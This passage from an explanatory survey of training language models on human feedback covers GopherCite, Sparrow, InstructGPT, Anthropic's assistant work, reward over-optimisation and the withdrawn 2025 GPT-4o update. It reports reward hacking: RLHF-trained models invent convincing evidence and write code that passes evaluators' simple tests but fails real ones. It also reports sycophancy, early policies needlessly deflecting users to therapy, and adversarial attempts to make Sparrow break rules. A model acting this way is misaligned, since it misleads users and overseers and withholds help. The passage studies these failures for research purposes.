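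Before choosing the better of two answers, labellers marked each one as plausible or not and as supported or not. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. It is supported if the quotation is enough to convince the labeller that the whole answer is true. In one case, GopherCite answered that strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quotation supported this, but the answer was not plausible because it did not explain anything. Another answer, which gave an exact date for an event in a poem, was plausible but unsupported because the quoted lines contained no date.

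The team gave the original model a few examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and asked labellers which were good, rather than paying people to write demonstrations. About 5,000 of the good answers became the first training set. The team then trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs. Like the labellers, it received the answer and the quotation but not the rest of the documents.

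The table shows how often people judged an answer both plausible and supported. The researchers used 115 short factual questions and 121 that asked for an explanation.

| System | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on approved answers, one attempt | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Trained on approved answers, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
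| Reinforcement learning with best-of-n | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human answer with human-chosen evidence | 83.5% | – |

The last system chose from 64 candidate answers for each factual question and 16 for each question that asked for an explanation. As with WebGPT, most of the improvement came from choosing among many answers (best-of-n). Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points, which is too large to tell from the table whether reinforcement learning adds anything to best-of-n. On questions that asked for explanations, the reinforcement learning policy's answers became less plausible as the reward model chose from more of them, a sign of over-optimisation.

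People preferred GopherCite's explanations to top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, compared with 69% for WebGPT. This gap doesn't show that GopherCite is worse, because Menick's team used different questions and labellers and kept only Reddit answers that included a link, which are better than average.

### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also answer "I don't know" when the reward model's score for its best answer is below a fixed threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. The reward model's score was a better guide to which questions to skip than the probability that the language model assigned to its answer.

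These percentages leave out the good answers that the system withholds. If it attempted all of 100 factual questions, it would give 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it attempts 70 and gets 90% right, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so it avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones. For explanations, the same calculation gives 19 bad answers avoided and 11 good ones lost, which is a much better trade-off. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

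GopherCite's reward model also learned to predict the yes-or-no judgments, which apply the same standard to every question. This may have helped a single threshold work across questions. A team whose reward model has learned only from comparisons should test a threshold on new questions before relying on it.

### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues tested a version of GopherCite on TruthfulQA. People found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. The original model, which gives no evidence, was truthful 31.0% of the time. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also claimed that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, quoting a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

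Labellers' comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true, so better instructions would help. Requiring a quote causes a harder problem. Hardly anyone has published a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the system has nothing to quote in support of the true answer. It did correctly answer a question about how much of the brain people use, because there are articles debunking the myth that they use only 10%. Other true statements depend on many facts. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, would require listing all the presidents' occupations.

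WebGPT's 75% on the same benchmark is much higher. Its labellers rated the trustworthiness of sources, while GopherCite used whatever the search returned, but the systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to this alone. A quotation can also be accurate, come from a respectable source and still mislead, for instance if it reports one study that several others failed to replicate. A labeller who sees only the quotation cannot know about the failed replications.

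### Judging one rule at a time

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, extended the method to conversations (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Sparrow decides for each reply whether to search for evidence. When it answered factual questions with evidence, people judged the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time.

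A reply can be well supported and still be unacceptable, so the researchers wrote 23 rules. One forbids financial advice and another forbids threats. Some cover falsehoods that labellers might otherwise let pass, such as a claim by the system to have a body. Labellers did two kinds of work:

1. They read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible replies.
2. They received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then reported whether they had succeeded.

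The second task produced examples of failures that ordinary conversations rarely contain. Glaese and colleagues trained one reward model to predict whether a reply breaks a given rule and others to predict which reply people prefer. They then trained the policy on both kinds of score. Afterwards, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The researchers stress that their list of rules is incomplete. They found that training could make some social biases worse, and no rule about a single reply can detect that effect.

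Narrow questions can also make labels more consistent. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reports that labellers of paragraph-length answers agreed more about specific kinds of error than about which of two answers was better, because the definitions were more concrete. However, extra labels do not always improve a reward model. Nakano and colleagues tried training theirs to predict some of the labellers' detailed judgments as well, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. Those judgments had been optional for most comparisons, so this was not a strong test.

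### Persuasive wrong answers

Evidence helps only if labellers have time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In the main task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from people who had read the passage without a time limit. The researchers trained the model with PPO against two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

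They then hired 35 experienced readers, gave each of them the passage, the question and the model's argument, and paid them more for correct decisions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the readers had three minutes, too little time to read everything. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write their own tests. Training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

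| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong decisions, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of their output more often. In the first row, readers were wrong more than 50% of the time after training, which is worse than tossing a coin. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

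Before training, the model's arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent, and the evidence they invented was more convincing. One argument persuaded a reader with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research. The model's programs became harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests.

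### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model had almost no chance to be right. The software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that for 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer. The reward models did not see the story, so the model could increase its reward by sounding persuasive but not by being correct. The trained model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

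They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the full stories.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

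Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team stands by its conclusion. It says that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that it deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real judges lack the time to check long documents. The critics answer that the original paper mentions neither choice.

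The human results still show that people under time pressure accepted more wrong answers from a model rewarded for sounding right. But the question-answering experiments are poor evidence of how large the effect would be in a well-run project, because withholding the text removed most of the reward for being correct. Wen and colleagues' control experiment supports this, since when they rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

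Given this dispute, a team building a question answerer should check that the policy has access to enough text to find the answer, and that the reward model is given evidence that distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. GopherCite's exact quotations would have ruled out invented passages, but not real passages chosen to mislead.

### Leaving some of the checking to programs

Some of this work no longer needs a labeller. A program can confirm that a quotation is exact, and a model trained for the purpose can estimate whether a passage supports a claim. *Learning to generate answers with citations via factual consistency models* (2024) uses such a model to filter a system's cited answers, then trains the system on those that remain. This avoids the ten minutes that WebGPT's labellers took over each comparison, but it has the same weakness as GopherCite's "supported" label, because a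 passage can support a false claim.

Since 2025, developers have also commonly trained search agents on questions with short, known answers, so that a program can mark the final answer. This rewards correctness directly, as in Wen and colleagues' control experiment, but it does not test whether the cited pages support the answer or work for long reports with no single correct version. For such reports, people are most useful for judging what these checks miss: whether the sources are trustworthy, whether the system left out contrary evidence and whether the report answers what the user wanted to know.

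A team can also measure how easily its labellers are misled. It has them judge the system's answers to a few hundred questions with known answers, within their usual time limit, and calculates the share of wrong answers they accept. If that share rises after training, the wrong answers have become more persuasive, and higher approval ratings are no longer good evidence of progress.

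## Training a model to follow instructions

People who judged Reddit summaries had to learn to assess only one kind of output. Users may ask a general assistant for a poem and then for advice on a contract, and the same reward model has to score both answers. What makes an answer good depends on the request, so labellers need written criteria that apply to every kind of request.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote guidelines for judging the outputs of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Under these guidelines, an output is helpful if it does what the user meant, truthful if it doesn't mislead, and harmless if it causes no damage to people, property or the environment. For example, a helpful answer does not assume that "football" means the American game, and a truthful one rejects a question's false premise instead of calling the matter unclear.

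These aims conflict when a user asks for something harmful. The researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They cared more about the evaluation standard, but training on it would have meant deciding which requests the model should refuse, which depends on the application. As a result, InstructGPT usually follows harmful instructions. When asked for biased and offensive text, the largest version produced output with an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

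### Prompts and demonstrations

GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives. When the researchers asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories. Customers therefore rarely sent it plain instructions, and the researchers had to ask labellers to write the first prompts. After training an early version of InstructGPT on these prompts, they collected more from customers who tried it on a test website. The website told customers that their data might be used for training. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each customer and tested the model only on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

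About 46% of the prompts used for the reward model were requests for a new piece of writing, 12% were general questions and 11% were requests for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English.

The researchers chose about 40 labellers by testing how well candidates agreed with the researchers' own rankings and judgements of which texts were sensitive, and how well candidates answered sensitive prompts.

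| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The demonstrations are less varied than the first row suggests, because the team made several training examples from one instruction by pairing it with different worked examples.

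### Turning a ranking into comparisons

The Bradley-Terry loss compares outputs in pairs, so the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. If a labeller ranks B first, A second, and C and D tied for third, the ranking yields five comparisons: B beats A, C and D, and A beats C and D. The researchers dropped ties, so they left out the pair of C and D.

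At these rates, the 33,207 training prompts would produce between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent judgments. Nine outputs can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so one ranking holds at most 18.5 bits of information, about half as much as 36 separate choices could. A labeller who misreads one output can also get all eight pairs that include it wrong. The number of prompts is therefore a better guide to the size of such a dataset than the number of pairs.

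The overlap between pairs also caused a problem in training. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model saw each output in up to eight separate updates and overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together:

loss for one prompt = average over its pairs of −log σ(r(preferred output) − r(other output))

Averaging gives a prompt with 36 pairs the same weight as a prompt with 6. It also saves computation, since the reward model scores each output once instead of once per pair. The team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable.

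### Losses on benchmarks and their repair

PPO with a KL penalty made the policy better at handling customers' requests but worse on several standard tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when each test question came with a few solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | PPO | PPO with text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
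| DROP (questions that need counting or sorting) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation, BLEU | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

A loss of this kind is known as an alignment tax. The researchers reduced it by having the policy go on practising GPT-3's original task, predicting ordinary text, during PPO. For every output that PPO trained on, the policy also trained on eight pieces of text from GPT-3's original data. The objective becomes

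objective = average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀) + γ × average log probability of the original text

with β at 0.02 and γ at 27.8. The last column of the table shows the result, and labellers liked the outputs about as much as before.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. With a model of 1.3 billion parameters, the team raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not recover. This is probably because the penalty restrains the policy only on the prompts used in PPO, few of which require the skills that SQuAD and DROP measure.

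The repair was also incomplete. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the repaired model scored 15.2. A model trained only by imitation scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the loss. Testing a model after each stage of training can show where it lost a skill.

### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had not been trained to treat a prompt as a request, so much of the information in it was of little use to someone who typed a plain instruction, and the labellers' preference does not mean that the smaller model contained more information.

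The largest InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with a GPT-3 of the same size, and 71% when the researchers first showed GPT-3 examples of instructions being followed. It won 73% against a same-sized model trained only on demonstrations, so the rankings and PPO improved considerably on imitation alone. The PPO run took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

The choice of prompts mattered too. The team trained two versions of GPT-3 on public collections of language tasks, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. InstructGPT won 78% of comparisons with the FLAN model and 79% with the T0 model. Public collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and short-answer questions, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

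InstructGPT also invented facts less often. In tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, it added information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers scored as both true and informative by an automatic judge rose from 25% to 69%. Human evaluators found only a small improvement, and the researchers acknowledge that the automatic score overstated the gain.

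To test whether InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of the 40 people who labelled its training data, the team hired more labellers from the same agencies, without the screening test, and used none of their judgments for training. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original group. The team also divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy.

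This is good evidence that the results carry over to similar labellers, but not that they carry over to users in general. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Labellers also had to guess what customers had meant by their prompts.

The instructions given to labellers can introduce a fault in the model. The researchers told labellers to reward answers that express uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. More careful labellers would not have prevented this, because they would have followed the instruction more closely.

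### Separate judgments of helpfulness and harm

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers chatted with a model of 52 billion parameters, which offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. In both cases, the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

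The researchers selected workers for how well they wrote and did not test their judgment. They later found that they and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time. Although the instructions said that lying isn't helpful, workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. A guide does not make labellers check facts, however detailed it is.

Because the team kept the two kinds of judgment separate, it could measure how far they conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at recognising the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harm did much worse than chance at recognising the more helpful one. This is to be expected because, for example, the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful.

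A single reward model can learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness if it learns when each applies, and larger models were better at this. When the researchers gave the harm data ten times as much weight, the smallest reward model (13 million parameters) lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest (52 billion) lost 1.5%.

Some early policies became useless on sensitive subjects, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a refusal is easy to learn and already scores near the top on harmful requests, while helpfulness takes longer to improve. Their data collection made this worse because workers always picked the more harmful reply. Conversations deteriorated from turn to turn, and the data contained few good replies in later turns, such as explanations of why a request is harmful. The team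 partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training. They advise others to have labellers choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst.

Their larger policies did better than the original models on five of six standard tests, without any text prediction during reinforcement learning. The smaller ones got worse. The larger policies' gains seem to conflict with the losses in InstructGPT, but a finding that training did no harm applies only to the skills tested. Of these six tests, only HellaSwag was also in Ouyang's set, and InstructGPT's largest losses were in reading comprehension and translation.

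### Retraining every week

For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly once a week, each time adding fresh comparisons of the latest policies' replies. They had found that reward models were least reliable for high-scoring replies, which were rare in the early data but common among a trained policy's replies. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's replies less varied, so the team gave workers several versions of the policy at once.

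Better replies are harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted workers' choices with 74% accuracy for replies from the initial model, 70% for replies selected by best-of-n and 67% for replies from the weekly policies. Falling accuracy in such a project can therefore be a sign that the policy has improved.

To check that the gains did not simply come from more data, the team trained two policies, each on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One set came entirely from the initial model, and the other was an even mixture of comparisons from the initial model, best-of-n and the weekly policies. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The experiment shows that collecting comparisons of better replies improves the policy, but it does not show the effect of weekly retraining alone, because the mixture also included best-of-n replies.

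### Instructions carried out in a game

Instructions can also call for movement rather than text. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, used a game called CerealBar, in which two players move through a 3D world and collect sets of matching cards. One player, a person, led by typing instructions, and the other, a program, followed them by moving, turning and stopping. While the program acted, the leader could press a button to approve or disapprove, or cancel an instruction that was going badly.

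The program began by imitating human players on 8,790 instructions. The researchers then turned button presses into rewards as follows.

1. An approval counts as +1 and a disapproval as −1. Each press is dated 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for the leader's reaction time.
2. All presses between the start of one action and the start of the next are added up. If the total is positive, the action's reward is +1, and if it is negative, −1. An action with no presses, or with a total of zero, gets no reward at this step.
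3. An action without a reward takes that of the next action that has one, up to eight actions later. The exception is a disapproved stop, whose reward is not passed back.

If actions start at 0, 1 and 2 seconds and the leader presses a button at 1.1 seconds, the press counts as coming at 0.9 seconds and applies to the first action. The third step is there because a leader may not know whether a turn was wrong until the program has taken a few more steps. This step raised the share of actions with a reward from 63% to 82%, while the share of wrong rewards stayed at about 7%.

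Between rounds, the researchers retrained the program on all the data collected so far with a method similar to REINFORCE. Over 11 rounds, people played 3,368 games and gave 46,573 instructions, at a cost of about $16,000. The share of instructions that the program carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, and most of the improvement came in the first six rounds.

Some of the improvement came from the players, who learned what to ask for. For example, they gave fewer instructions involving several cards. To measure this effect, the researchers ran the original program alongside the final one at the end, without telling players which they had. The original succeeded 70.4% of the time and the final program 83.6%. Roughly a fifth of the apparent gain was therefore due to the players. Any product that learns from its users needs a similar test, because a rising success rate may mean that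 users have given up on difficult requests.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared several versions over five rounds. A version that ignored disapproval was correct 76.8% of the time in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for the full method. A version that began with about a quarter of the demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2%, but players rated only 2% of its first games positively. The program learned about as much from feedback as it would have from demonstrations from the same number of games.

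### Answers in words and in actions

| | InstructGPT | Bai and colleagues | CerealBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the feedback | Contractors, mostly on customers' requests | Crowd workers, on their own requests | Players, on their own instructions |
| What they judged | A whole answer, ranked against 3 to 8 others | A whole reply, compared with one other | Single actions, approved or disapproved |
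| When | After reading the answers | At each turn of a conversation | While the program moved |
| Main measure of success | Share of comparisons won | Share of comparisons won | Share of instructions carried out |

A CerealBar player knows exactly what the instruction meant but sees only one attempt at following it. InstructGPT's labellers had to work out the meaning from the prompt, though they could reread nine answers to it and rank them.

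A player can disapprove of a single wrong turn, while a ranking judges each answer as a whole. An outsider can also check whether the program collected the right card in this game, but there is no equivalent check for a story about a frog. This leaves the program little room to win approval by flattery, which is a real danger when users rate a chatbot's replies.

A model that wins 71% of comparisons has not necessarily given good answers 71% of the time, so a team that needs to know how often its assistant succeeds has to measure that separately. Ouyang and colleagues did this by having labellers mark whether each output attempted the correct task.

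### Human comparisons in current assistants

Developers soon began to replace some human comparisons with feedback from AI models. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic still trained its initial helpful models on human comparisons of helpfulness, but used AI feedback instead of human labels for harm. Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on the earlier human labels.

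Comparisons can also train the system that does the grading. Models often grade long research reports against a rubric, or list of criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), general rubrics written by people were hardly better than chance at predicting which of two reports readers preferred. The researchers therefore used human preferences to train a model that writes a new rubric for each question, which raised the accuracy to about 65%. That accuracy is still modest, but the improvement suggests that a single written standard for all requests can be too general to rank good answers, and that comparisons can supply what it leaves out.

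OpenAI's recent documents describe the role of human feedback only in broad terms. The July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data, and states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. In the card for the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. Neither statement specifies how much of the grading depends on human comparisons.

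Some types of request probably need human judgment more than others. A program can run code or check the answer to a sum, so training on those tasks doesn't require people to compare answers. But about 57% of the requests in InstructGPT's data were for new writing or ideas, and the reward for those has to come from people's judgments, a model trained on those judgments, or a model applying criteria that people have written.

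## How optimising a learned reward fails and how to detect it

A policy's reward can keep rising after its output has stopped improving, and there are three common causes. The reward model may give wrong scores to outputs unlike those it was trained on. The labellers may keep making the same mistake, which the reward model then learns. Or the labellers may want different things, so no single score can represent all their preferences.

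Each cause needs a different remedy. To identify the cause, a team can take about a hundred pairs of outputs from the trained policy and have the usual labellers judge them under their usual conditions. A few careful judges then assess the same pairs with more time and whatever evidence they need.

- If the usual labellers reject the outputs that the reward model scores highest, the reward model is at fault.
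- If the usual labellers choose those outputs but the careful judges reject them, the labellers are making a consistent mistake.
- If the careful judges disagree with each other, but each makes the same choice again a week later, they probably want different things.

### Errors on unfamiliar outputs

The Reddit summaries described earlier got worse as their predicted scores rose. Measuring this relationship precisely would take a huge number of human judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimised policies against the smaller models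 and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

They found that the true reward depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point:

best-of-n: true reward = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b log d)

The true reward is zero at the start. The coefficient a describes how fast it rises at first, and b describes how quickly the gains shrink as the policy moves away from its starting point. Researchers have to estimate both from data, separately for each method and reward model.

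If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the true reward is d − 0.25d². It peaks at d = 2, where its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). By the best-of-n formula given earlier, reaching that divergence takes about 150 samples.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence, in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
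| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the best possible gain, and 60,000 samples are hardly better than 4. The peak is broad, so a small overshoot does little harm.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The same a and b would put the peak at d = 20, a KL divergence of about 400, but in practice the two methods have different coefficients. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds at d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

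Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to outputs outside the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data but stop being better beyond a certain length. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of true reward on average. The true reward then rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

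Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

The experiment treats its artificial labeller as always right, so it measures the reward model's errors but not people's mistakes. The large and small reward models also had the same architecture and may share weaknesses. If they do, a comparison with real people would show a larger gap.

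### What later work added

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits such methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons to the law. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the labeller and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

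√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The practical advice is to let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a looser limit risks over-optimisation and a tighter one wastes data. The square-root form explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human labels.

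In best-of-n tests reported in *APLOT* (2025), the true reward still levelled off or fell for several newer reward models once the KL divergence passed 2, which happens with only about 19 samples.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show how well it will work for training a policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared two kinds of language-model judge for stories. Judges trained to reason before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than those that answered immediately. But when the judges supplied the preferences for training a policy, the ones that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings, as scored by a third, larger judge trained on Reddit votes. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, because it rests on one judge's scores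 and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, it is a good reason to test a reward model on the output of policies trained against it.

A team with several human ratings per item can estimate the early part of the curve before optimising. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) predict a gain of Ad + Bd², the same shape as the best-of-n law. A depends on how closely the reward model's scores follow human ratings overall, and B depends on how good the items with scores far from the model's average are. A negative B means that the gain is starting to level off. Two reward models with the same correlation can therefore produce different gains. The predictions for summaries and translations are more accurate than those based on correlation alone, but only for KL divergences up to 0.1. Even best-of-2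 can reach 0.19, so the method can help detect a poor reward model but cannot locate the peak.

### Labellers and reward models that favour length

People often prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason, since they can contain more useful information. The preference can be slight. In the human comparisons analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

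Training can greatly amplify a slight preference. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the gain in reward came from length. They trained policies with PPO on three datasets and compared outputs of similar length from before and after training.

| Dataset | Source of preferences | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain due to length | Win rate over imitation, learned reward | Win rate over imitation, length as the only reward |
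|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT answers | Hired labellers | 100 → 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical answers | Upvotes | 203 → 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | A language model | 59 → 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

Training with a reward based only on a target length worked about as well as training with the learned reward. However, AI models judged these comparisons, and they may be biased towards longer answers. Picking the longest of eight answers won only 48% to 57% of comparisons, so the length reward did more than add words. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the policy wrote more descriptive answers instead.

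The reward model is part of the cause. Its scores for WebGPT answers had a correlation of 0.72 with length, although the labellers favoured longer answers only slightly. When the researchers balanced the training data by length, the correlation disappeared, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, so it had apparently learned little from those comparisons except to score longer answers higher.

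A simple test for length bias, from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), is to measure a judge's accuracy separately on pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. The bias is the difference between the two, so if the accuracies are 80% and 55%, it is 25 points. *BiasReducer* (2026) provides a harder set of real pairs, in which people preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the length of answers to school mathematics questions without changing whether they were correct, and found that some newer reward models instead penalise length.

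Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for each token. Its answers got shorter, but they also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a team that tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They also reviewed 30 published corrections for such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. They recommend checking several traits at once, such as length, confidence and flattery, in the newly trained policy's output.

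### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When users rate agreeable replies highly, a reward model that accurately predicts those ratings will reward sycophancy.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

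OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main reward favours a frank reply by one point and the users' ratings favour a flattering reply by two. The flattering reply scores higher overall once the ratings make up more than a third of the total weight.

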